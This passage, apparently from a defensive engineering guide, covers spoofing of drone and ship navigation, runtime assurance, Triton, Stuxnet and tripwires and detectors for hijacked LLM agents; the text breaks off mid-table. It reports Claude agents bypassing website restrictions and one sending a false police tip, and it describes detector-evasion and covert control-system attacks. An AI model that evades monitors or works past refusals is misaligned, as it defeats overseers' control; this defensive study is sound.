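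A wider margin only delays the failure. The owner could allow for 120 metres of drift, but at 1 metre per second the error would pass that limit after two minutes and reach 600 metres after ten. A sudden jump of 600 metres would be easy to notice, but a drift this slow could pass for the effect of a light wind.

An attacker can also use spoofing to make a fence cause harm. If a drone over a crowd falsely appears to be outside its permitted area, a fence that cuts the motors will drop it on the crowd. Dill and colleagues consider a power cut acceptable over an uninhabited field, but suggest more complex measures near people, such as stopping the motors and opening a parachute. The owner should choose an action that would be tolerable anywhere the drone is allowed to fly, because an attacker may be able to choose where to trigger it.

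Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed real vehicles with the owners' consent. In June 2012, at White Sands in New Mexico, they spoofed a small helicopter drone from about 600 metres away. The false signals indicated that the hovering drone was rising, so the autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot took over before it hit the ground.

A year later the team tried the method on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing in the Mediterranean. From on board, they transmitted weak false signals and gradually raised their strength until the ship's receivers followed them. The bridge display then showed the yacht drifting off course, and the crew steered to correct it. Each correction took the yacht away from its true course, but the display showed it back on track and no alarm sounded. The drone experiment shows that spoofing can make an autopilot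 do something dangerous, but the yacht experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on a human supervisor, because the crew were attentive and still steered the yacht where the attacker wanted.

**The captured RQ-170.** In December 2011, Iran announced that it had brought down an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone. It showed a largely intact aircraft on television, and President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for it back. It is therefore well established that Iran had the drone, but not how Iran got it.

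An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which left it on autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to counterfeit, so the Iranian account can be true only if the drone fell back on civilian signals or Iran had another way to compromise it. Neither government has published evidence that would settle the question. The Texas experiments used civilian receivers, so they make the account more plausible but don't confirm it.

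**Recent interference.** Spoofing and jamming have since become a routine hazard near conflicts. Maritime analysts blamed satellite interference for the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* near Jeddah in May 2025. A year later, Russian transmitters sent Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace. Drone owners can no longer assume that only a specialist laboratory could produce false positions.

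### Navigation that resists spoofing

One remedy is to authenticate the satellite signals. Europe's Galileo system began an operational service of this kind in July 2025. Its satellites add a cryptographic code to the data they broadcast, so a suitable receiver can reject forged data. An attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, which also shifts the computed position, so a geofence shouldn't depend on this service alone.

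The other remedy is to compare the satellite position with one from a different source, such as an inertial unit. This measures a vehicle's acceleration and rotation and calculates how far it has moved without any outside signal, but its errors build up over time. A constant error of 0.001 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½ × 0.001 × 120² = 7.2 metres after two minutes, so the 120-metre disagreement in the earlier example would stand out. After 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), the inertial and satellite errors would both be 2 kilometres, and the comparison would no longer work.

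Many navigation systems continually correct the inertial estimate with satellite fixes. This keeps errors small in normal flight, but a slow false drift in the fixes may pull the inertial estimate along with it. Comparing the two is useful only if the fence keeps a separate inertial estimate, uncorrected since a position the owner trusts, such as the launch pad.

Safeguard combines satellite, inertial and altitude sensors, and Dill and colleagues allow for another position source on missions that need more assurance. This could be a camera that matches the ground below with stored images, although it works poorly over water or in fog. It could also be a magnetometer, because the Earth's magnetic field varies slightly from place to place. In April 2025 the Australian company Q-CTRL reported flight trials of a system that navigates by these variations. For a drone that stays near one site,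 radar or cameras on the ground may be simpler, if their data reaches the fence over a link the attacker does not control.

When the sources disagree, the fence should usually make the drone slow down, stop relying on the satellites and land at a place chosen before the flight. Continuing to rely on the satellites would defeat the purpose of comparing sources, and cutting the motors would let an attacker bring the drone down by causing a disagreement.

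### Runtime assurance

A fence that accounts for speed and braking is a simple case of runtime assurance, in which a small trusted controller takes over from a complex one when the next action could make an accident unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how one such system, Auto GCAS, saved a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a turn of nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled the jet out of its dive.

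The method distinguishes two sets of states, where a state describes everything relevant about the vehicle at one moment, such as its position and speed. The allowed set, *C*ₐ, contains every state that breaks no rule now. The safe set, *C*ₛ, contains only the allowed states from which the trusted controller can keep the vehicle within the rules for ever. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. Its state is allowed because it hasn't hit anything, but isn't safe because it can't stop in time.

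In symbols, the safe set lies within the allowed set and has this property:

*x*(*t*₀) ∈ *C*ₛ ⇒ *x*(*t*) ∈ *C*ₛ for all *t* ≥ *t*₀

If the state *x* is in the safe set at time *t*₀, it stays there at every later time. This property depends on the controller. A car with worn brakes has a smaller safe set than one with good brakes.

The simplest way to maintain this property is a switch. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is:

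- *u* = *u*_desired, if φ(*x*, *u*_desired) ∈ *C*ₛ
- *u* = *u*_backup, otherwise

Here *u* is the command that reaches the motors, and φ predicts the state one time step ahead. The switch passes on the main controller's command if the next state would still be safe. If not, it sends the trusted controller's command.

If we ignore position error, the earlier drone is in a safe state when it is at least *v*²/8 from the boundary, which is its braking distance at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s that is 50 metres. Suppose the switch checks every half-second and the main controller commands the drone to continue at full speed. If the drone is 62 metres from the boundary, it will be 52 metres away at the next check, so the switch lets it continue. If it is 58 metres away, it would be only 48 metres away at the next check, so the switch makes it brake immediately, and it stops 8 metres from the boundary.

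Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds whatever the main controller does. They were thinking of untested or very complex controllers, such as neural networks, but the same reasoning covers a main controller that takes orders from an attacker. Engineers also don't need to repeat the safety proof when the main controller changes. Ancel (2024) reports NASA flight tests on small drones in which such a mechanism ran independently of an uncertified autopilot. The mechanism estimated the risk during flight and carried out emergency manoeuvres by itself or through the pilot.

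The guarantee depends on three conditions, each of which a hijack can undermine. First, the attacker must not be able to change the trusted controller or the safe set, so they cannot be implemented as ordinary software inside the autopilot. Second, the measured state must be close to the true one, so spoofing defeats runtime assurance as easily as it defeats a plain fence. Third, the vehicle must behave as the model predicts. Designers can allow for some uncertainty by shrinking the safe set, as they would for wind, but an attacker's false signal is not bound by limits measured in normal flight.

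The safe set also has to exclude the harm an attacker would want to cause. Auto GCAS prevents an F-16 from hitting the ground, but it would not prevent a conscious pilot from flying to the wrong country. If an owner is worried about a hijack, the rules should therefore keep the system out of forbidden areas and prevent dangerous speeds near people, as well as prevent crashes.

### The Triton attack

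Chemical plants and refineries have long kept a trusted safety instrumented system separate from the main control system. It monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure and shuts the process down if they become dangerous. If an attacker takes over the main system, the safety system should still prevent an explosion or a toxic release. In 2017, attackers took over the safety system as well at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which later press reports identified as Petro Rabigh.

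The plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program and compare results, so that one faulty processor cannot cause or prevent a shutdown. This design protects well against random faults but gives little protection against an attacker who changes the program on all three processors.

Part of the plant shut down unexpectedly in June 2017. The staff and the supplier examined the equipment and treated the event as a mechanical fault. On 4 August several safety controllers shut the plant down again. This time investigators found malicious software on an engineering workstation that staff used to program the controllers. The security company FireEye named the software Triton when it published its findings in December.

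The attackers had entered the company's networks and moved through them to that workstation. From there, Triton communicated with the controllers the same way Schneider's own programming software does. Each controller has a physical key switch that should be in the "program" position only while an engineer is making changes. At this plant, staff had left switches in that position, so the controllers accepted the attackers' changes.

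Triton could then place code in a controller's memory that allowed further changes even after someone turned the key back. This was possible because the controller relied on software to read the physical switch's position and respond to it, and the attackers had altered that software.

The attackers appear to have exposed themselves by mistake. According to FireEye, the processors in a controller compared their programs, found a mismatch and went into a safe state, which stopped the process. FireEye judged that the attackers were trying to gain the ability to cause physical damage and did not mean to shut the plant down. A changed safety program could have failed to respond while the attackers used the main control system to raise pressure to a dangerous level. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

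In March 2022 the US Justice Department published charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. It alleged, in a case that has not gone to trial, that Gladkikh and others had caused both shutdowns and later researched similar refineries in the United States.

In the Triton attack, the comparison between the safety system's three processors worked as designed and the plant stopped safely, which is why some people read the incident as a success for the safety system. The comparison was there to catch faults, however, and the plant's owner could not have counted on the attackers' error, because a more careful attacker might have made the same change to all three processors without causing a mismatch.

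The safety controllers and the main control system were separate machines with separate programs, but attackers could reach both through the plant's networks. A plant's owner can use the inventory of paths to check whether any route to the safety program starts in the main control system or the office network. Keeping the engineering workstation disconnected and locked away except during changes removes the path the attackers used. The safety system can still send out its readings through a one-way link, a device with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. Staff should also keep the key out of the switch and treat an unexplained shutdown of a safety controller as a possible attack until they compare its program with a trusted copy.

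### Limits that software cannot change

Some limits contain no software that an attacker could alter. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes the force of the spring. It has no network connection and needs no sensor reading, so the Triton malware could not have switched it off. It works the same way whether the pressure comes from a fault or an attack.

The size of the equipment can also set a limit. Suppose a water plant needs at most 20 litres of a chemical an hour. A hijacked controller could give ten times the highest normal dose if the pump can deliver 200 litres an hour, but only one and a half times if the pump can deliver no more than 30. A small supply tank would limit the total amount.

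Drones have similar limits. One that flies at 20 m/s with ten minutes of charge can travel at most 12 kilometres in still air, or 18 kilometres with a 10 m/s tailwind. A surveillance drone on a 100-metre tether can't fly more than 100 metres from its anchor point unless the tether breaks. Motors that cannot push a drone past 10 m/s also limit the force of a collision, because a drone at that speed carries a quarter of the energy it would at 20 m/s.

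The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, shows the danger of replacing physical limits with software. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that cut off the beam in a dangerous configuration. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection, and between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Investigators later found a related software error in the Therac-20, but its interlocks had blown fuses instead of letting the error harm patients. No attacker was involved, but the interlocks would also have worked against one because they did not depend on the software.

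Physical limits are inflexible. A small pump can't meet an unexpected demand, and a drone with a short battery life has to land more often. The parts that impose these limits also wear out, and anyone with basic tools and access to the site can change them. Engineers normally size relief valves for plausible accidents, but an attacker may combine failures that would never occur together by chance, such as closing every outlet while running every heater at full power. An owner who relies on such a valve should check whether it is large enough for the worst combination of actions the controller can take.

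### Limits on time and area in US weapons policy

Both policy and engineering limit where and when an autonomous weapon may act. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The main rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

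*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive in AGORA's public archive of AI policies, requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from its operator before continuing. The directive also requires protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. It does not cover unarmed vehicles such as camera drones, even though a hijacker could fly one into a crowd.

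A time limit helps against a hijack in the same way as an expiring permission, and a clock inside the weapon is harder to falsify from outside than a satellite position. An area limit has all the weaknesses of a geofence. How well either limit works depends on who can set it. If an attacker controls the operator's terminal, the weapon receives the attacker's "intentions", and any further input it requests also comes from the attacker. The directive leaves the choice of mechanism to designers and to other military standards. To withstand an attacker posing as its commander, a weapon would need limits that someone other than its operator sets before launch, in a component that accepts no changes during the mission.

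The wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

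A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would manage the risks of a quick rewrite of its autonomous weapons policy. Gallego (2026) was concerned about changes that would speed up deployment, compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. An accident could cost the United States its access to bases abroad, and Gallego argued that this gives adversaries a motive to cause one by manipulating "hastily fielded systems", as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. Such an adversary would need a weapon to strike only one wrong target, so even a short time limit might not be enough without a reliable limit on where the weapon can operate.

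## Detecting a hijack with tripwires

Permissions, monitors and physical limits still leave a hijacked system free to do whatever its task requires. To stop harm within those limits, the owner first has to notice the hijack, and login records won't reveal it because the system's credentials are valid. A tripwire is a check or decoy that raises an alarm or triggers a response when a hijacked system touches it. The four main kinds fail in different ways.

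| Tripwire | What raises the alarm | Typical false alarm | Hijack it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Someone uses a fake key, file or tool | A legitimate agent or a curious employee tries it | One that needs only what the task already uses |
| Fixed rule | An action breaks a rule that should have no exceptions | The rule is out of date | One that stays within the rules |
| Statistical detection | Behaviour differs from a learned pattern | A new but legitimate task | One that resembles normal work |
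| Independent sensor | Two measurements of the same thing disagree | A sensor is worn or badly calibrated | One that falsifies both measurements |

An attacker who controls the device that raises an alarm can silence the alarm, as the intruder at Maroochy did. The equipment that checks a tripwire and reports the result must therefore be outside the hijacked system.

### The base-rate problem

Hostile actions are usually a tiny share of everything a system does, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day.

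- True alarms: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8 per cent

If *π* is the share of actions that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

In this example, catching every hostile action would raise that share only from 8 to 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent. An owner choosing between detectors should therefore compare their false-alarm rates first.

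Someone also has to investigate the alarms. At five minutes each, 1,090 alarms take about 91 hours, which is more than eleven people can do in a working day. People soon stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false, as operators did in some US weapons tests.

Published tests of detectors for language-model agents tend to hide this problem because they contain far too many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. A detector that does extremely well in such a test can still be unusable where only one session in a thousand is hostile.

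### Decoys

A honeytoken is a piece of false data, such as a password or a customer record, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way to generate honeytokens, credits Spitzner with formalising the idea. Juels and Rivest later applied it to password files by storing false passwords, called "honeywords", alongside each real one. A thief who cracks the file can't tell which password is genuine, and logging in with a false one alerts the owner.

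Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem because harmless work almost never involves them. Suppose only 30 of the 100 hostile actions touch a decoy, and one harmless action in 10 million does so by accident. The owner then gets 30 true alarms a day and one false alarm every ten days. The decoys miss most of the hostile actions, but they raise few enough alarms that someone can investigate every one.

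Industrial systems can have decoys too. At Maroochy, the investigator renumbered station 14, and the old number then worked as a decoy until the intruder started using another one.

When the service that accepts keys raises the alarm on detecting a decoy key, the alarm works even if the attacker controls all of the agent's software or has copied the key to another computer.

Decoys mainly catch attackers who are exploring or trying to gain more access. Many hijacks never touch a decoy because the attacker already has everything the attack needs. A fake administrator password is of no use to an attacker who wants an email assistant to forward a contract, a drone to fly into a crowd, or a controller to stop its pumps.

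Even an attacker looking for access may ignore a decoy in the wrong place. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, set up a simulated records service with a debugging page that leaked a genuine key. In two sessions with decoys elsewhere on the service, the attacking agent ignored them all, took the genuine key and exported the records. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a small language model under three conditions:

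- With the genuine key still on the page, the agent exported the records in all 20 sessions.
- With the page removed, it never succeeded.
- With a decoy key on the page, it never succeeded, and it used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions. The service blocked it each time.

All of the prevention therefore came from removing the leak, while the decoy added an alarm that identified the attacker. These agents attacked from outside, but a hijacked agent searching for more access would probably behave much the same way.

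Language models also weaken the assumption that only attackers touch decoys. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and was blocked. This was a single run with a small model, so it can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that owners should test decoys with the agents that will work near them. Ghifiardi recommends treating such an alarm as strong but not conclusive evidence and responding with something reversible, such as the 15-minute block in these tests.

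### Rules that must never be broken

A rule with no legitimate exceptions, such as paying only approved accounts or never flying a drone above its permitted height, can also serve as a tripwire. The monitor that enforces the rule already detects attempts to break it, so the owner only needs to make sure that a refusal alerts someone. For instance, when seL4 limited an agent to the functions its task used, any of the blocked calls could have revealed the hijack.

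Rules and decoys work well together. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) describes a detector that checks every tool call before it runs. The detector adds three fake tools to the agent's list, with names so obviously malicious that no ordinary task should need them. It also plants fake credentials and checks that values such as account numbers and email addresses are on an approved list.

On AgentDojo, AgentShield detected 117 of the 129 hijacks that Rassul and Rashid counted as successful on GPT-4o mini (90.7 per cent) and all 125 on GPT-5 mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs on GPT-4o mini. Most alarms came from the approved list, which raised 120 on GPT-4o mini, compared with 15 from the fake tools. The fake credentials raised no alarms in the standard tests because the agents never opened the files that contained them.

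These detection rates are less certain because Rassul and Rashid elsewhere give attack success rates of 10 per cent for GPT-4o mini and zero for GPT-5 mini over the same number of runs. That would mean about 51 successful hijacks for the first model and none for the second, not 129 and 125. The false-alarm result is clearer, but 485 runs are too few to establish a rate of exactly zero, and the true rate could be as high as 0.79 per cent. At that rate, at least 70 per cent of alarms would still be real if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked, false alarms could outnumber true ones by almost ninety to one.

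When attackers knew about the defence and tried to avoid it, AgentShield still caught every successful attack on the two OpenAI models but missed 7 of 41 on two open-weight models. Rassul and Rashid traced all seven misses to two gaps in the list checks, which an owner could close. They could not close a more basic gap, which is that an attacker who uses only approved tools and recipients, for instance by emailing an existing contact, breaks no rule and touches no decoy.

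### Statistical detection

Statistical detectors might catch such an attacker, because they learn a pattern from past activity and flag whatever does not fit. An agent that normally reads five emails and writes a summary would stand out if it read 500 and sent one to a new contact, even if its permissions allowed both.

Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors on records of finished agent sessions. Two were trained on examples of normal and hijacked sessions. One is a simple statistical model that counts which tools the agent used, and the other is a neural network that uses the order of the tool calls. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set. They calculated how many alarms would be real if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked.

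| Detector | Hijacks detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, AgentDrift sessions | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network, AgentDrift sessions | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo sessions | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo sessions | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The statistical model ranks a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one 88 per cent of the time, a respectable score on the usual measure. But it would raise about twelve false alarms for every true one. If only one session in a thousand were hijacked, 0.4 per cent of its alarms would be true.

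The trained detectors also depended heavily on conditions staying the same. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, as if every tool were new, the neural network's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent. Randomly hiding some names during training kept the rate at 7 per cent or below. Switching to another set of sessions was worse, with every detector trained on AgentDrift doing no better than chance on AgentDojo. A detector that reads the full text of a session was nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark, largely because it had learned phrases peculiar to that benchmark. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either set, did much better on AgentDojo, though Meta had evaluated it there before.

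*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites another detector with similar trouble, which wrongly flagged 66.7 per cent of harmless data. Detectors that scan incoming text for injections, instead of watching what the agent does, can miss subtler attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reports that a set of text patterns detected about 92 per cent of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler ones. Text classifiers can also raise false alarms, and one flagged 97.5 per cent of harmless Kurdish messages in Rassul and Rashid's tests.

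Owners should therefore test a statistical detector on records from their own agents, and test it again whenever the tools or tasks change. At these false-alarm rates, the detector is more useful for choosing which sessions to review than for sending alerts that wake someone at night. It shouldn't rely on anything the attacker can easily vary, such as the length of an incoming email.

### Stuxnet

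All these detectors need truthful records, which a hijacked system may not supply. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz while showing operators normal readings.

The plant's control network had no direct internet connection, so Stuxnet spread through USB sticks and local networks, using several flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not know about. It searched for computers with the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, and replaced the file through which that software communicates with controllers. It changed a controller only if the attached equipment matched the arrangement at Natanz. The replacement file then hid Stuxnet's additions from any engineer who inspected the controller's program.

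The centrifuges at Natanz enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. They broke down often, so a protection system closed valves around a failing machine and released excess pressure. An early version of Stuxnet hijacked this system's controllers and closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges. According to Ralph Langner, a German security consultant who analysed the code, the malware first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. Both the operators' screens and the data that automatic alarms relied on showed normal pressure.

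A later version of Stuxnet attacked the motors. It raised their speed to about 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, then returned it to normal. About 27 days later, it slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. During each change, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, which updated the speed shown in the control room, so the screens kept displaying the last normal value.

Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 and early 2010. Stuxnet is a plausible cause, but these machines also failed for ordinary reasons, so nobody outside Iran can say how many it destroyed. The security company Symantec later found that someone had submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. The operation therefore lasted at least two and a half years before anyone identified it, and the plant's own alarms did not lead to the discovery.

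Those alarms were useless as tripwires because their data came from the hijacked controllers. A pressure gauge or vibration sensor wired to a separate display would have shown readings that didn't match the operators' screens. Langner pointed out that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the motors change speed if they had taken off their ear protection. The engineers could also have used a clean computer to read the controllers' programs and compare them with trusted copies.

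### A secret variation in the commands

Separate sensors on every machine are expensive, but Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to check whether readings from existing sensors are live. CITRIS's *Secure Control Against replay Attacks*, a seminar abstract on the work, compares a replay attack to burglars playing back old security video during a break-in. The defence adds a small, secret random variation, known as a physical watermark, to every command. Genuine readings soon reflect the latest variation, but a recording reflects an old one.

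Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, set out the mathematics. They describe a plant by two equations:

- *x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ + *w*ₖ
- *y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ + *v*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the true state of the plant at step *k*, such as its levels and speeds, *u*ₖ is the command, *y*ₖ is the set of sensor readings, *w*ₖ is random disturbance and *v*ₖ is sensor noise. The matrix *A* describes how the state develops, *B* describes how commands change it, and *C* describes what the sensors measure.

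The controller predicts each reading, and a detector examines the prediction error *r*ₖ. It adds up the squared errors over the last *T* steps, scaled by their normal covariance *Z*, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold *η*:

*g*ₖ = Σ *r*ᵢᵀ*Z*⁻¹*r*ᵢ > *η*

Without a watermark, the detector's response to a replay depends on the matrix *M* = (*A* + *BL*)(*I* − *KC*), where *L* determines how the controller reacts to the estimated state and *K* determines how strongly a new reading corrects that estimate. If *M* is stable, as it is in many plants, the controller's estimate settles into agreement with the recording, and the detector raises alarms no more often than on a normal day. If *M* is unstable, the error grows until the detector almost certainly raises an alarm.

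The watermark changes the command from the best one, *u*ₖ*, to *u*ₖ* + Δ*u*ₖ. The variation Δ*u*ₖ averages zero and has covariance *Q*, so a larger *Q* means a stronger watermark. In normal operation, each term in the detector's sum averages *m*, the number of sensor readings. During a replay it averages

*m* + 2 tr(*C*ᵀ*Z*⁻¹*CU*), where *U* = *MUM*ᵀ + *BQB*ᵀ

and "tr" means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The price is less precise control. Engineers measure control performance by a cost *J*, which penalises both deviations from the target and the effort of correcting them. The watermark raises it by

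Δ*J* = tr[(*V* + *B*ᵀ*SB*)*Q*]

where *V* is the penalty on effort and *S* measures the future cost of disturbing the state.

A tank with one pump and one level sensor illustrates the trade-off. Let *A*, *B* and *C* equal 1, the disturbance variance be 1 and the sensor noise variance be 2. Let the penalty be 1 on squared level errors and 2 on squared pump adjustments. Then *Z* = 4, *S* = 2 and *M* = 0.25, so *M* is stable and an ordinary detector would miss a replay. The last column of the table gives the number of readings after which the detector's total would, on average, be three standard deviations above normal.

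| Watermark *Q* | Control cost *J* | Average term during a replay | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.00 | Never detected |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.05 | About 6,300 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.53 | About 63 |

With one reading per second, the weak watermark takes about an hour and three-quarters to expose a replay, and the strong one takes about a minute. Making a watermark ten times as strong exposes a replay a hundred times faster, but with ten times the performance penalty. A detector that compares the readings with the record of past variations should be faster than this simple one.

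Liu and colleagues describe a watermark that leaves normal control unaffected. It alters each reading at the sensor and reverses the change before the controller uses it. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermarks to plants that the linear equations describe poorly, and *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) extends them to controllers that give more weight to rare large errors.

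A watermark is useless if the hijacked machine both adds and checks it. At Natanz the attackers had control of the controllers, so only a watermark that other equipment added and checked could have exposed the 21-second loop. Watermarking the valves would also have been difficult, because a valve that is either open or shut can't be varied slightly.

### Attacks that remain undetectable

*Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* points out that earlier watermark designs assumed the attacker would not use live data to build convincing false readings. An attacker who does can sometimes produce readings identical to a healthy plant's, and no detector that uses only those readings can then catch the attack.

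In a covert attack, the attacker knows *A*, *B* and *C* and can change both the commands and the readings. Adding *a*ₖ to each command shifts the state by an amount *s*ₖ, which the attacker can calculate from *s*ₖ₊₁ = *As*ₖ + *Ba*ₖ. The sensors then measure *C*(*x*ₖ + *s*ₖ) + *v*ₖ. If the attacker subtracts *Cs*ₖ, the defender receives

*C*(*x*ₖ + *s*ₖ) + *v*ₖ − *Cs*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ + *v*ₖ

which is the reading the plant would have given without the attack. It even contains the correct watermark, because the genuine command is still part of *x*ₖ.

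In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker doesn't need to falsify any readings. For example, if a sensor measures only the combined contents of two connected tanks, commands that move liquid from one tank to the other can make the second tank overflow without changing the reading before the spill begins.

Better sensors help against both attacks, but a stronger watermark helps against neither. The covert attacker has to correct every reading the attack affects, so one sensor on a separate wire can reveal the attack. A level sensor on each tank would reveal the transfer. An owner who can afford only a few independent sensors should place them to measure the worst outcomes in the inventory directly.

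An attacker can also do limited harm by keeping the prediction errors just below the alarm threshold. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) calculates how far such "zero-alarm attacks" can push a plant from its normal state, and finds that detectors that consider a series of readings have an advantage over those that consider only the latest. An owner can use a similar calculation to check whether the largest undetectable deviation is safe.

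### Detecting a hijack before the harm is done

An alarm prevents harm only if detection and response together take less time than the harm does:

*t*_detect + *t*_respond < *t*_harm

The response time is measured from the alarm, and the other two times from the start of the hijack. Suppose a sewage well overflows three hours after its pumps stop. If a separate float switch raises the alarm after 20 minutes and a crew needs 90 minutes to arrive and start a pump, the crew prevents the spill at 110 minutes. If the crew were four hours away, the well would overflow before they arrived, and the alarm would help only with the cleanup. At Maroochy, the engineers already knew about the intruder when the worst spill happened.

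The owner can improve any of the three times. A decoy that an attacker is likely to touch early shortens the time to detection, and a bank that holds an agent's payments for an hour delays the harm. When harm takes only seconds, no person can respond in time, so the alarm has to stop the system automatically.

The response can be very fast. In a test on Google's cloud service, Ghifiardi's system refused the attacker's next export no more than 303 milliseconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy, while a legitimate client continued uninterrupted. That figure excludes the time before the attacker reached the decoy. In a test with several agents, three used a decoy key between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving it, and a hijacked agent with real permissions could do a lot of damage in that time. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested examine sessions only after they finish,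 so they can help with clean-up and catch repeated attacks but can't prevent the first.

An incident at Anthropic shows how long detection can take even at a company that studies such behaviour. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. No attacker had hijacked the model, which was carrying out a test in which Anthropic had told it to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

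Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The delay covers both detection and notification, so Anthropic may have noticed earlier. It did little harm in this case because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police still called the delay "unacceptable", and a hijacker would have had those 81 days to continue.

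Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, along with others in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The other incidents make it harder to use refused actions as tripwires, because an agent that hasn't been hijacked may keep trying to get past a refusal so that it can finish its task.

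Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check for some of the company's tests. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have flagged the false tip, because that test was supposed to use live websites. A fixed rule outside the model that held every form submission for review could have stopped the tip before it reached the police, but someone would have had to review the harmless submissions too.

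## Stopping a hijacked system and taking it back

After an alarm, the owner has to stop the system while an attacker is still giving it orders. Six methods are common, and they differ mainly in how much they depend on software or links that the attacker may control.

| Method | What it depends on | Could a hijacker block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command over the normal channel | The usual link and the system's own software | Yes, by controlling either one |
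| Stop command over a separate channel | A second link that ends in a part able to halt the system by itself | Yes, by jamming the second link or controlling the part where it ends |
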